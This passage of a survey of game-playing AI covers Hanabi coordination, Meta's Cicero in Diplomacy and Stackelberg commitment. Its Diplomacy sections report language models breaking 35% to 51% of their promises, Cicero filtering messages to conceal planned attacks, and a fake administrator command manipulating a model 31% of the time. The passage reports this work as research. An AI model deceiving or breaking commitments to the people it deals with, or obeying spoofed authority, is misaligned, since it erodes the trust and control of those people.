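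### Partners with different conventions

All these scores come from teams that share a blueprint. Programs that train separately can each develop good conventions and still misunderstand each other.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a game between two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2, in a smaller version of Hanabi with three colors and one life. The yellow 1 was already on its stack. GPT 5.2 held a playable red 1 and a useless second yellow 1, which an earlier hint had identified as a 1. Gemini hinted "1" again, which pointed to both cards, and predicted that its partner would play the newly identified red 1. But GPT 5.2 followed a common human convention that players give hints only about cards that will be playable at some point. It took both cards to be playable and chose the older one, the yellow 1. Gemini correctly worked out what the hint revealed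 but mispredicted how its partner would interpret it.

Off-belief learning is one way to reduce such misunderstandings. It trains programs that don't rely on arbitrary conventions. The first program reads a partner's past moves almost entirely for their literal content, and each later program learns to interpret moves as if the program before it had made them. Fukushima and colleagues tested five levels of this training. The average risk of the cards played, judged by literal information alone, rose from 7.8% at the first level to 24.1% at the fifth, but the share of plays that failed fell from about 6% to 2%. The later programs were getting more information from each other's choices.

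Another approach rewards a program during training for acting unpredictably. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) proves that, in an idealized setting, a large enough reward leads every training run to the same policy, whatever its starting point. Programs trained this way set a new record for Hanabi games between independently trained partners. The reward can lower a program's score with copies of itself, but having the program choose its most probable action after training often offsets this loss.

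### Tests with people

A program could instead learn human conventions from recorded games, then train to play as well as possible with a network that imitates people. But this has the same problem as best responses to an opponent model, because the program may discover odd moves that work well with the network but confuse a real person.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, tried to prevent this. They first trained a network to imitate human play, using about 235,000 games. Paired with itself, it averaged 19.72 points. They then used piKL, a human-regularized search method that Cicero also uses, to improve on the network's play while penalizing departures from it. The network's human-like policy is called the anchor policy. A strong penalty produced play like that of average people, and a weaker one produced more skilled play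 that still resembled theirs.

This gave Hu and colleagues a partner model covering a range of skill levels. They trained their program to play well with that model, again penalizing moves that people would be unlikely to make. During games, the program also searched, staying close to its trained policy unless another move looked much better. They added this last search mainly to catch disastrous mistakes in situations that training hadn't covered.

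In the first experiment, 56 testers each played one game with an unfamiliar human expert, one with this program, and one with a simpler program trained to play with the original imitation network. Nobody knew who their partner was.

| Testers | With a human expert | With the simpler program | With the human-regularized program |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
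| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

The new program averaged 2.64 points more than the human experts, but that is only about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference. Expert testers did much better with other experts than with either program. Hu and colleagues think this is because experts share a few well-known sets of conventions, while most of the training games came from less experienced players.

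In the second experiment, experts alternated between the two programs for up to 20 games. They averaged 22.23 points with the human-regularized program and had perfect games 32% of the time, compared with 21.21 points and 23% with the simpler one. With just over 100 games per program, neither difference was statistically significant at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.097 and 0.058). Hu and colleagues didn't test the parts of their method separately, so the experiments don't show how much search contributed.

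Recruiting people for such tests is difficult and expensive. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) uses networks trained on human games as stand-in partners, but acknowledges that only direct play with people can fully validate them.

A program can also do better with people by accounting for how they will interpret its hints. Fukushima and colleagues reanalyzed about 2,000 games between people and three older, rule-based programs. Two of the programs chose hints to prompt a particular action from the person, and the third didn't. Based on literal information alone, the cards people played had a 38% to 41% chance of failure across all three programs. But their plays failed only 14.4% of the time with one of the first two programs, compared with 34.4% with the third. The difference from the third program also held when the same people played with more than one of the programs.

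The person can also learn about the program. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) trained Hanabi programs to follow strategies described in plain language. People coordinated with these programs much more effectively when they knew the instructions.

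## Cicero: predicting human allies and rivals in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, an ally may attack on the next turn, so a program has to predict both whether and how people will cooperate with it. Hanabi programs can assume that their partners want to help, because all the players share one score.

In Diplomacy, seven players control European powers on the eve of the First World War and compete for 34 supply centers. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at once. A unit normally can't dislodge an equally strong defender, but other units can support its attack, including another player's. Players therefore need each other's help, though no promise is binding. Anyone who controls 18 centers wins outright. If nobody does by the end of the game, each player's share of the score is proportional to the square of their number of centers. A player with 10 centers against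 six players with 4 each gets 100/196, or 51%. Two players can both gain at the expense of the others, even though the shares always add up to 100%.

Meta's Cicero plays Diplomacy and negotiates in ordinary English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how it combines a language model with a search that looks one turn ahead.

### Predicting people who also plan

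As in Hanabi, a program trained only by self-play may not share its partners' conventions. DORA, an earlier Diplomacy program trained this way, was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. It did poorly with humanlike players in the full game, according to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

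Imitation has a different weakness, which Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) describe in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. Networks trained to copy human moves tend to play worse than the people they copy. When the researchers added tree search to such networks in chess and Go, the networks won more games and predicted human moves slightly better. Because people plan ahead, a model of them should also do some planning.

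Their method for games with simultaneous moves is piKL, which Hu and colleagues also used in Hanabi. It assumes that each player chooses the policy π that maximizes

*u*(π) − λ × sum over *a* of π(*a*) × log(π(*a*)/τ(*a*))

where *u*(π) is the expected score against the other players' current policies and τ is the human-like anchor policy. The sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π is from the anchor, and λ is the anchor strength. The solution is the Ataraxos formula without the magnet, which gives each action *a* a probability proportional to

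τ(*a*) × *e*^(*Q*(*a*)/λ)

where *Q*(*a*) is the action's expected score.

For example, suppose people in some position choose the first of two actions 80% of the time, but the second is worth 0.1 more. With λ = 0.1, the formula multiplies the second action's weight by *e*, raising it from 0.2 to 0.54, and leaves the first at 0.8. Dividing both by their total, 1.34, gives the first action a probability of about 0.60 and the second about 0.40.

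| Anchor strength λ | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 74% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.03 | 12% | 88% |
| 0.003 | almost never | almost always |

Like the poker programs, a program using piKL starts with rough policies for all players and adjusts them together. In each round, it applies the formula to every player and averages the results with the earlier policies. Jacob and colleagues prove that in two-player zero-sum games this process approaches a Nash equilibrium to within an error that shrinks as λ decreases, but they have no such proof for seven players.

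In Diplomacy without negotiation, piKL with λ = 0.1 predicted people's orders about as accurately as the imitation policy did, and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that policy. DORA predicted only 29% of the orders correctly.

### How Cicero chooses its orders

In the paper's supplement, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain each step of a turn. First, a network trained on human games predicts each player's orders from the board, recent orders and Cicero's conversations. This prediction is called the anchor. In one example, Cicero is playing France and offers England a truce. If England accepts, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw its fleet. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance that England will attack.

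Next, Cicero uses piKL to predict the other players one at a time. Conversations are private, so Austria can't react to what Cicero has arranged with Italy. To predict Austria, Cicero runs 256 rounds of piKL between Austria and itself, with an anchor based on their conversation. In each round, a faster network that doesn't read messages supplies orders for the other five players.

This gives six separate predictions, but the players may have coordinated in conversations that Cicero can't see. Suppose France is equally likely to attack Ruhr or Munich, and Germany is equally likely to support an attack on either. Germany will support the right attack half the time if they choose independently, but nearly always if they have talked. Cicero draws 1,000 combinations of orders from its separate predictions, then gives more weight to those that the faster network considers more likely than if the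 players chose independently. If that network expects the two to match 90% of the time, each matching combination gets a weight of 0.45/0.25 = 1.8 and each mismatch gets 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. In the reweighted prediction, Germany supports the right attack 90% of the time.

Finally, Cicero picks the action with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + 0.003 × log τ(*a*)

The anchor has little influence here. In the two-action example, people prefer the first action four to one, but this adds only 0.003 × log 4, or about 0.004, to its score, so Cicero chooses the second. For comparison, the average player's share of a game is 0.143.

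Cicero repeats this planning whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays its latest choice when the turn ends. Its prediction of what the other players will do therefore changes with the conversation, but stays fixed during the last step of planning, when Cicero compares its own possible orders.

### A player of unknown type

In Cicero's version of piKL, each simulated player draws an anchor strength at random in every round from six values between 0.001 and 0.3. The stronger the anchor, the more the player follows human habits instead of playing for points. Cicero adjusts the six values to the position, for instance raising them when the outcome is more uncertain.

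The simulated Cicero also draws its anchor strength at random, although the real one always uses a low value. With the unadjusted strengths, a random type in the two-action example would choose the second action about 76% of the time. Cicero chooses it every time, but predicts the other players' moves as if they were facing the random type. Brown, Dinan and colleagues explain that it does this because the other players don't know Cicero's true type.

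The slip-of-paper game shows how much the searcher can gain from this ignorance. Suppose the searcher comes from a pool of players. Half follow human habits and go left half the time, and the other half play for points and always go right. The opponent can't tell them apart, so it expects left 25% of the time. Its best response is down, which gives a searcher that goes right 3 points. If the opponent knew that the searcher always goes right, it would choose up and hold the searcher to 2.

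The fixed prediction is correct here because the opponent is responding to the pool, which one searcher barely changes. It would be wrong if programs like this one made up more than two thirds of the pool, because left would then be played less than one time in six and the opponent would switch to up.

Noam Brown, one of Cicero's designers, defended the mismatch in an online discussion of a video of one person playing against six opponents known to be Cicero. The team had designed the program for anonymous games drawn from a large pool of players, where people can reasonably assume that anyone they betray might retaliate. Cicero therefore benefits from a reputation for tit-for-tat without having to earn it. If everyone knew which player was the program, he wrote, the search should assume that they also knew its actual anchor strength. Cicero would then play a much more mixed and less exploitable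 policy. In the slip-of-paper game, it would play the equilibrium policy and score 2.67 points instead of 3.

The use of different anchor strengths for prediction and play comes from Diplodocus, a program for Diplomacy without negotiation. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues compared two versions of it with DORA and with BRBot, which learned to play as well as possible against an imitation of people. Each program played 50 games against six people, who knew that one player was a program but not which one. The average scores were:

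| Program | Against a mix of other programs | Against people |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% ± 4% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% ± 4% |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% ± 4% |
| DORA | 13% | 13% ± 3% |

They argue that BRBot suffers because it expects too many blunders, since people avoid very bad moves more reliably than the model that imitates them. BRBot also overfits to that model's quirks, much as an unrestricted search did in Ataraxos. The games against programs support this explanation, but in games against people the difference between BRBot and Diplodocus is within the margin of error.

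### Treating a move as evidence of an agreement

An imitation network can predict cooperation from a message that is usually a sign of it but does not cause it. In an example from Brown, Dinan and colleagues, the network gave England a 94% chance of sending an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, which England had not agreed to do, and the network's prediction changed to an 85% chance of Belgium. In human games, people mostly send such thanks after a real agreement.

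Programs that simply imitated people had the same weakness in simulated games. Against six of them, Cicero's average score rose from 32% to 50% when it sent about four times as many messages. Against six copies of Cicero, the extra messages made no clear difference. Cicero's search gives some protection because it also checks whether the orders a message suggests would benefit the player who received it.

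A similar problem can arise with moves, and Cicero's design contains two steps where it might. The first is in the self-play that trains Cicero's value network. No one exchanges messages during this training, because simulating conversations would cost too much. Instead, one network learns the joint policy of all seven players, including the coordination that negotiation produces in human games. Training then scores an action by

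*Q*(*a*) = E[*V* given *a*]

where *V* is the value of the resulting position. The average is over the orders that the other players tend to give when this player chooses *a*, even though everyone moves at the same time.

The second step occurs in the pairwise predictions. When Cicero simulates itself and Austria, for example, it samples the other five players' orders given both its own move and Austria's.

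The designers present both steps as ways of modeling private dialogue, which is a shared cause of the players' moves. Suppose two neighbors agree to attack a third player on 30% of turns, and both hold on the rest. A joint attack gains each of them 3 points, a lone attack loses 2, and holding earns 0. In the records, neither neighbor ever attacks alone, so the expected value conditional on attacking is 3. But if a search chooses to attack without an agreement, and the neighbor still attacks 30% of the time, attacking is worth 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.5. Conditioning caused the same error in the traffic models.

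The shortcut is partly justified in training because a player who wants to attack can usually propose it first. If the neighbor would accept, 3 points is a fair estimate of the value of proposing the attack and then carrying it out. The estimate is too high if the neighbor would refuse, because attackers in the records got help only when someone had agreed to give it. Training reduces this error by favoring combinations of orders that benefit everyone involved and by staying close to human play.

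During a game, the justification is weaker because Cicero can see its own conversations. If it has arranged nothing with Russia, its own attack on Turkey doesn't make Russia more likely to join in. Brown, Dinan and colleagues justify the sampling by unseen talks among the other five players, or between them and the player Cicero is predicting. Neither is a reason to condition on Cicero's own move. Doing so makes more sense from Austria's side, since Austria can't see Cicero's other conversations and could learn about them from what Cicero does. But the same samples also determine how good each move looks to the simulated Cicero. The simulated Cicero may therefore expect too much help, and Austria's predicted policy would then be a response to that mistake.

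The damage is limited because Cicero makes its final choice by evaluating all its possible orders against the same prediction of what the other players will do. The conditional steps affect that choice only indirectly, through the predictions and the learned values.

Brown, Dinan and colleagues also compared value networks trained with and without coordination:

| Training | Score against six coordinating programs | Score among programs that act independently |
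|---|---|---|
| Players act independently | 47% | 26% |
| Players coordinate (Cicero) | 55% | 22% |

Assuming that the other players would coordinate helped when they did and hurt when they didn't. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of conditioning on a player's own move from the benefit of expecting the others to coordinate.

### Choosing messages by their predicted effect

Cicero's language model writes each message to fit an intent, which is a set of planned orders for Cicero and the recipient. Cicero's own orders are the ones it currently plans to play. For the recipient, it chooses the orders that are best for Cicero among those the recipient is reasonably likely to give. The messages are therefore mostly honest when Cicero sends them, but it can still break a promise if a later conversation changes its plan.

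Honest messages can also reveal too much, such as where Cicero is about to attack. To prevent this, Cicero drafts eight messages. It adds each one separately to the conversation, recomputes the recipient's anchor, and runs piKL again to predict the recipient's orders. It then scores each message by how well its own planned action would do against those orders. If the best and worst scores differ enough, which the designers intended to happen about 15% of the time, Cicero discards the three worst messages and picks one of the others at random.

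Cicero predicts that the recipient will react to the message but not to Cicero's orders, which the recipient can't see. This is an ordinary causal prediction, because the recipient reads the message before choosing. Diplomacy experts compared messages that passed the filter with messages it had removed. When they had a preference, they favored the message that
had passed in 62% of cases.

Other filters remove messages that make no sense or contradict Cicero's plan, but they miss some. In a test game, Cicero suggested that Italy move to Venice, then objected to the idea when Italy agreed.

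### Forty anonymous games

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. It averaged 25.8% of the score, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked second among the 19 participants who played at least five games.

The other players didn't know that a program was taking part. In earlier experiments without negotiation, some people said they had tried to identify the program to attack it. The league therefore tested Cicero in the conditions it was designed for, where its opponents had no reason to treat it differently from anyone else.

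Negotiation helped Cicero coordinate with other players, but it still coordinated less than humans did. Brown, Dinan and colleagues counted the times one player supported a move that another player made. Cicero took part in 2.6 of these supported moves per game, and would have taken part in 2.1 if it had used the orders it planned before each turn's conversations. The human players averaged 3.5.

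Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero models only how a conversation will affect the current turn, not how its messages might affect its relationships over the rest of the game. The inputs to its value network include the board and recent orders but not the messages. If Cicero breaks a promise, the network's estimate can reflect the damage only if it shows up on the board or in the orders. A former ally's loss of trust could therefore hurt Cicero more than the search predicts.

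### When people know a program is playing

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested Cicero in 24 games in which people knew that at least one player was a program. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero took the other places. The copies won 20 games. They would have won about 14 if everyone had played equally well, because they held 99 of the 168 places.

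The players had to guess who was a program, and their guesses improved during the game. They also marked which of their own messages were lies, reporting 273 to Cicero and 45 to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages people sent, but people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other. Lies made up about 5.3% of the messages people sent to Cicero and about 2.0% of those they sent to each other, so people lied to Cicero nearly three times as often.

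Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute this to a belief that Cicero doesn't hold grudges. Brown said anonymity protected the program, and that protection seems to have weakened here once people could recognize Cicero. The more mixed policy he proposed would make Cicero's orders harder to anticipate on a given turn, but it wouldn't by itself make Cicero punish a player who had lied to it three turns earlier.

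People were also more suspicious of Cicero than its behavior justified. They judged 14.4% of its messages to be lies, compared with 7.1% of other people's. Yet a program that compared messages with the orders that followed flagged broken commitments in 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. The program's figures are rough, since only about half of the broken commitments it flagged were real.

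Cicero was also less persuasive than people. Before each negotiation, players recorded the orders they planned to give, so Wongkamjan and colleagues could see when a suggestion changed someone's mind. People's suggestions to each other succeeded 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for Cicero's suggestions to people. The researchers conclude that Cicero wins mainly through tactics. In another 180 games, seven copies of Cicero played each other, and three of them could send messages. The most useful kind of message gained those three an average of 0.2 supply centers over sending random ones, with a margin of error that included zero, while playing as France instead of Russia made a difference of 2.8 centers.

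These games differed from the league in several ways, including longer turns and multiple copies of Cicero per game, so they don't show how many points Cicero lost because people recognized it. Cicero still won most of the time.

### Language models as players

General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) give a model a written description of the board, its legal orders and a private diary. The model then writes its messages and orders. It doesn't run a search like Cicero's, so any predictions about the other players come from its own reasoning.

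Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises of four models released in 2025, over eight games each, using another language model as the judge. The average share of promises broken ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi K2. All four broke promises to support someone or join an attack more often than promises to stay neutral. Kimi K2 negotiated aggressively with weak opponents but showed more restraint with strong ones, which the researchers take as a sign that it was modeling its opponents.

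Language models can also be easy to manipulate. In one test, every other power began as Turkey's enemy, and the model playing Turkey had to win them over. Lying worked 11% of the time, while a fake administrator's command to obey worked 31% of the time. The recipients were all copies of one small model, Mistral Small, so other models may be harder to fool. The fake command offers the recipient nothing, and Cicero's search would give little weight to orders that were bad for Cicero, whatever the message said.

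Negotiating doesn't always help a strong planner. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) reports that negotiation often had counterintuitive effects on models such as OpenAI's o1. Duffy and colleagues found that o3 clearly outscored Kimi K2 without negotiation, but the difference nearly vanished when the models could talk. They suggest that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to take territory from its allies. Final scores alone aren't enough to test explanations like this. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) argues that most studies of language models pay too little attention to the negotiations.

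*DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model trained to approximate equilibrium policies, building on the methods behind Cicero. The model outperformed Cicero using 1.5% as much training data. It breaks each turn into a series of smaller decisions instead of choosing a complete set of orders at once. Its training examples came from other programs' equilibrium searches, and early tests suggest that adding such a search during play would make it considerably stronger.

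## Equilibrium and commitment in games that are not zero-sum

Poker programs such as ReBeL revise the opponent's predicted policy along with the searcher's own, until each is close to a best response to the other. In a two-player zero-sum game, this gives the searcher a policy it could safely announce in advance. In other games, the searcher can lose points by using this method, even if it predicts the other player perfectly.

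### Announcing a policy in a zero-sum game

Suppose the searcher in the slip-of-paper game has to announce its policy, and the opponent then plays a best response. If the searcher announces its equilibrium policy, going left one time in six, it earns 2.67 on average, because no reply can lower that. No other announcement can earn more, because the opponent could go up a third of the time whatever the searcher announces, which limits every searcher policy to 2.67, and a best response leaves the searcher with no more than that.

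The same argument works in any finite two-player zero-sum game. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem shows that each such game has a value that both sides can secure by mixing. Conitzer (2016) explains in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that announcing the best mixed policy therefore neither helps nor hurts. *Deterministic Stackelberg Strategies in Robotaxi Assignment Games* (2026) applies the result to two competing firms. If the firms can randomize, a single calculation finds both an equilibrium and the best policy to announce.

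The opponent may know the probabilities but must not be able to predict the random draw. If it also knew the searcher's random seed, it could hold the searcher to 2 points or less.

The argument also requires that the opponent's best response is the reply that hurts the searcher most. In a general-sum game, the other player's best response maximizes its own payoff, which may not minimize the searcher's.

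### Garrabrant's card game

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant devised a game in which this difference matters. The searcher draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to a second player, the guesser. The guesser then states a probability *p* that the card is high. The searcher loses *p*² dollars whichever card it holds. The guesser loses *p*² dollars if the card is low and (1 − *p*)² if it is high.

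A guesser who believes the card is high with probability *b* expects to lose *b*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *b*)*p*². This is smallest when *p* = *b*, so the guesser states its honest estimate. The game is played only once, but the guesser is very good at working out how the searcher makes decisions.

The players' interests aren't directly opposed. If the searcher never shows its card and the guesser says 1 instead of 1/2, the searcher's loss rises from $0.25 to $1 and the guesser's average loss rises from $0.25 to $0.50.

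Suppose the searcher's model comes from games in which nobody showed a card, so it predicts that the guesser will say 1/2 after silence. The searcher shows a low card, because showing it costs nothing and silence costs $0.25. It stays silent with a high card, because showing it costs $1. Its expected loss averages $0.125 over both cards.

This would be correct if the guesser said 1/2 after silence whatever the searcher's policy. But a guesser who knows that the searcher shows low cards takes silence to mean a high card. The searcher then loses nothing with a low card and $1 with a high one, an average of $0.50. If it had never shown either card, it would have lost only $0.25.

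The searcher can also show low cards only some of the time, with probability *x*. It is then silent with a high card in half of all games and with a low card in (1 − *x*)/2 of them. After silence, the guesser therefore says

*p* = (1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − *x*)/2) = 1/(2 − *x*)

The searcher is silent in (2 − *x*)/2 of all games and loses *p*² dollars each time, so its average loss is

(2 − *x*)/2 × 1/(2 − *x*)² = 1/(2(2 − *x*))

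| Share of low cards shown, *x* | Guesser's estimate after silence | Cost of silence with a low card | Cost of showing a low card | Average loss over both cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | $0.25 | $0 | $0.25 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | $0.44 | $0 | $0.33 |
| 3/4 | 0.80 | $0.64 | $0 | $0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | $1 | $0 | $0.50 |

Showing high cards doesn't help either. An accurate guesser's estimates average 1/2 over many games, whatever the searcher's policy, so the average of *p*² is 1/4 plus the variance of *p*. Any policy that sometimes shows a card makes the estimates vary and therefore costs more than $0.25.

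### Why equilibrium search also shows the card

Never showing a card is the best policy, but it isn't part of an equilibrium. If the guesser says 1/2 after silence, a searcher with a low card does better by showing it. This holds in every row of the table, because silence always costs the searcher something and showing a low card costs nothing. In equilibrium, the searcher therefore shows every low card, the guesser always knows which card the searcher holds, and the searcher loses an average of $0.50.

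A search like ReBeL's would still reach this result, even though it would recompute the guesser's estimate each time it revised the searcher's policy. When *x* is 1/2, silence with a low card costs $0.44 more than showing it, so the search raises *x*. When *x* is 3/4, the difference is $0.64, so the search raises *x* again. Each comparison uses the guesser's current estimate, so it leaves out the effect of a higher *x* on the cost of holding a high card. The search would have to compare the average losses in the last column to find that silence is better.

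A better model of the guesser wouldn't help, because at equilibrium the searcher already predicts correctly that the guesser will say 1 after silence. This prediction gives the searcher even more reason to show a low card.

The searcher would do better in a version of the game with a referee, like the one used to explain ReBeL, because it could announce that it will show neither card and would then lose only $0.25.

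### Stackelberg commitment

A commitment is a policy that one player chooses and the others know before they choose theirs. In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a policy and the other (the follower) plays a best response to it. In Garrabrant's game, the searcher's best commitment is to never show a card.

Conitzer uses a smaller example, with the leader's points first in each cell:

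| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays top | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the leader and follower move at the same time, the leader plays top, which is better for it whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays left, so each gets 1. If the leader commits to bottom, the follower plays right and the leader gets 2. The leader can do better by committing to play bottom 51% of the time and top otherwise. The follower still prefers right, and the leader averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. As the probability of bottom falls toward one half, the leader's average approaches 2.5.

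Merely saying "I will play bottom" doesn't work, because the leader would gain a point by playing top instead, whatever the follower does, and the follower knows this.

The best mixed commitment is never worse for the leader than an equilibrium, as long as the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. This is because the leader can always commit to its equilibrium policy, and the follower's equilibrium policy is still a best response to it. Committing to a single action can be much worse than playing an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a follower who knows the leader has committed to rock can always win by playing paper.

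The leader also has to know the follower's payoffs. In the example, suppose the follower gets 1.1 points for top and left instead of 1. If the leader plays bottom 51% of the time, left is worth 0.539 to the follower and right is worth 0.51. The follower plays left, and the leader gets 0.49 instead of 2.49. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (2017) extended the study of uncertainty about the follower's payoffs from one-shot games to game trees.

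### Searching for a policy to commit to

In a one-shot game, a computer can find the best commitment quickly. For each of the follower's actions, it calculates the leader's best policy among those that make that action a best response, then picks the one that gives the leader the highest payoff. In game trees with chance or hidden information, the problem is NP-hard, so exact methods soon become impractical as the game grows.

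Ling and Brown (2021) adapted safe subgame solving to this problem in *Safe Search for Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*. They use an example game to show how improving a blueprint during play can backfire. Chance picks one of two branches, and on each branch the follower either exits or stays and enters a subgame. The leader's points are again listed first.

| Branch | Follower exits | Follower stays, blueprint | Follower stays, after naive search |
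|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, −1 |
| Right | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |

Against the blueprint, the follower stays on the left and exits on the right, so the leader averages 1.5. Naive search improves the leader's result in both subgames, and the leader would average 2 if the follower kept the same choices. But the follower knows the leader will search, so it exits on the left and stays on the right, and the leader averages 0.5.

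Ling and Brown's safe search limits how much the value of each subgame can change for the follower. Here, staying must remain worth at least 0 on the left and at most 2 on the right. The follower then has no reason to change its earlier choices, so the leader can correctly treat them as fixed while it searches.

The limits have to cover every subgame the leader might search, including those that play doesn't reach. In another example, the follower decides whether to stay before chance picks one of two identical subgames. If the leader searches in only one of them, the follower still stays and the leader's average payoff rises from 1 to 1.5. If the leader would search in whichever one chance picks, the follower exits and the leader gets 0.

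In the largest two-stage games tested, the leader averaged about 1.41 with a solver that worked on the whole game for up to 1,000 seconds, 1.38 with the blueprint, and 1.87 with safe search, which never needed more than 20 seconds for a subgame. In five-card Goofspiel, safe search raised the leader's score from 5.03 to 5.29. The whole-game solver had found no improvement after 10,000 seconds but reached 5.65 after five hours. Loosening the limits sometimes helped, but in a version of Leduc poker where the house takes a fee, loosening them too far left the leader worse off than with its blueprint.

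A value network like AlphaZero's is also hard to use here, because a position may have no single value for the leader. In an example from *Function Approximation for Solving Stackelberg Equilibrium in Large Perfect Information Games* (Ling, Kolter and Fang, 2022), the follower can exit, which gives both players 0, or stay. If it stays, the leader chooses between 10 points for itself and −1 for the follower, or −1 for itself and 1 for the follower. Without a commitment, the leader would take the 10 points, so the follower exits. If the leader commits to choosing each option half the time, staying is worth 0 to the follower, the same as exiting, and the leader averages 4.5 if the follower stays.

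If the leader has to promise the follower *k* points, the position is worth (9 − 11*k*)/2 to the leader. For instance, if exiting gave the follower 0.5, the leader would have to promise 0.5 and could get only 1.75.

Ling and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict this whole trade-off for each position. Small errors can do serious harm, because the follower may leave if the leader promises slightly more than it can deliver. Their method limits the leader to promising payoffs known to be achievable. They tested it on a 25-round game called Tantrum, in which the leader can gain only by threatening to take a point from both players. Ordinary backward induction gives the leader 0 in this game, while the network's policies were close to optimal. In a harder version with payoffs that varied between rounds, performance fell as the game got longer. The method covers only games without hidden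 information, and it allows the leader to recommend moves to the follower.

Other methods recompute the follower's response for each policy the leader tries. *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022) does this in reinforcement learning by simulating how the followers adapt to the leader's current policy before scoring it. *Double-oracle sampling method for Stackelberg Equilibrium approximation in general-sum extensive-form games* (Karwowski and Mańdziuk, 2019) uses Monte Carlo tree search to sample follower policies, then builds, for each one, a leader policy to which it is a best response. This method found the best commitment in the vast majority of test games. General guarantees for learning such policies are harder to obtain. According to *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2026), earlier proofs mostly covered only local or long-run convergence, or required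 restrictive assumptions.

### What makes a commitment credible

All these methods assume that the follower knows the leader's policy and believes the leader will keep to it. In Garrabrant's game, a searcher with a low card can save $0.25 by breaking its commitment, so the guesser needs a reason to expect the searcher to stay silent.

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) considers a defender who allocates guards and an attacker who observes the defender's policy with some probability. As Conitzer explains, if guards who can protect a set of targets can also protect any subset of it, the defender's best commitment is also an equilibrium policy, so the defender can use it without knowing whether the attacker has observed it. Garrabrant's game has no such policy, because the best commitment and the equilibrium require opposite actions with a low card.

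Repeated play can support a commitment because the follower can respond if the leader breaks it. Suppose the searcher and guesser play repeatedly, and the guesser assumes after seeing one low card that the searcher will always show them. Showing the card saves the searcher $0.25 now but costs it $0.25 on average in every later game. The searcher therefore does at least as well by staying silent if there is always at least a 50% chance of another game, since it then expects at least one more. But if both players know which game is the last, the searcher has no reason to stay silent in that game, and by backward induction it has none in the earlier games either.

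A player's reputation can also make its commitments believable, but *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that this requires accurate monitoring and patient players. In anonymous games, Cicero instead benefited from a general assumption that any player might retaliate if betrayed. The follower may also exploit the leader's attempts to influence it. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) cites results showing that a leader may be unable to get close to the value of its best commitment if the learning follower is strategic or noisy.

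Published code can make a commitment credible even in a game played only once. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes CliqueBot, which cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma only if the other program's code is identical to its own. If both players submit CliqueBot, they cooperate, and neither can gain by switching programs because the other player's CliqueBot would then defect. But even a trivial difference in the code ends cooperation. Programs that look for a proof that the other program will cooperate, such as FairBot, avoid this weakness.

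Players often have only partial access to each other's programs. They may be able to query a model without seeing its weights, or know only which family of models it belongs to. Duclaux and colleagues found that programs in simulated prisoner's dilemmas cooperated more as they received more information about each other.

Reading a program may also cost something. In an example from *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024), Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000. She gains $20,000 if it cooperates and loses the $100,000 if it steals the money. She can pay $2,000 to learn how likely it is to cooperate. If she pays, she will lend as long as the robot cooperates at least five times in six, so Bob has no reason to make it more reliable than that. But at that rate Alice only breaks even on the loan and can't recover the $2,000,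 so she doesn't pay to check. In the only equilibrium, she refuses to lend. If she can also lend on safer but less profitable terms, Bob has a reason to make the robot cooperate about 88% of the time, and both can gain.

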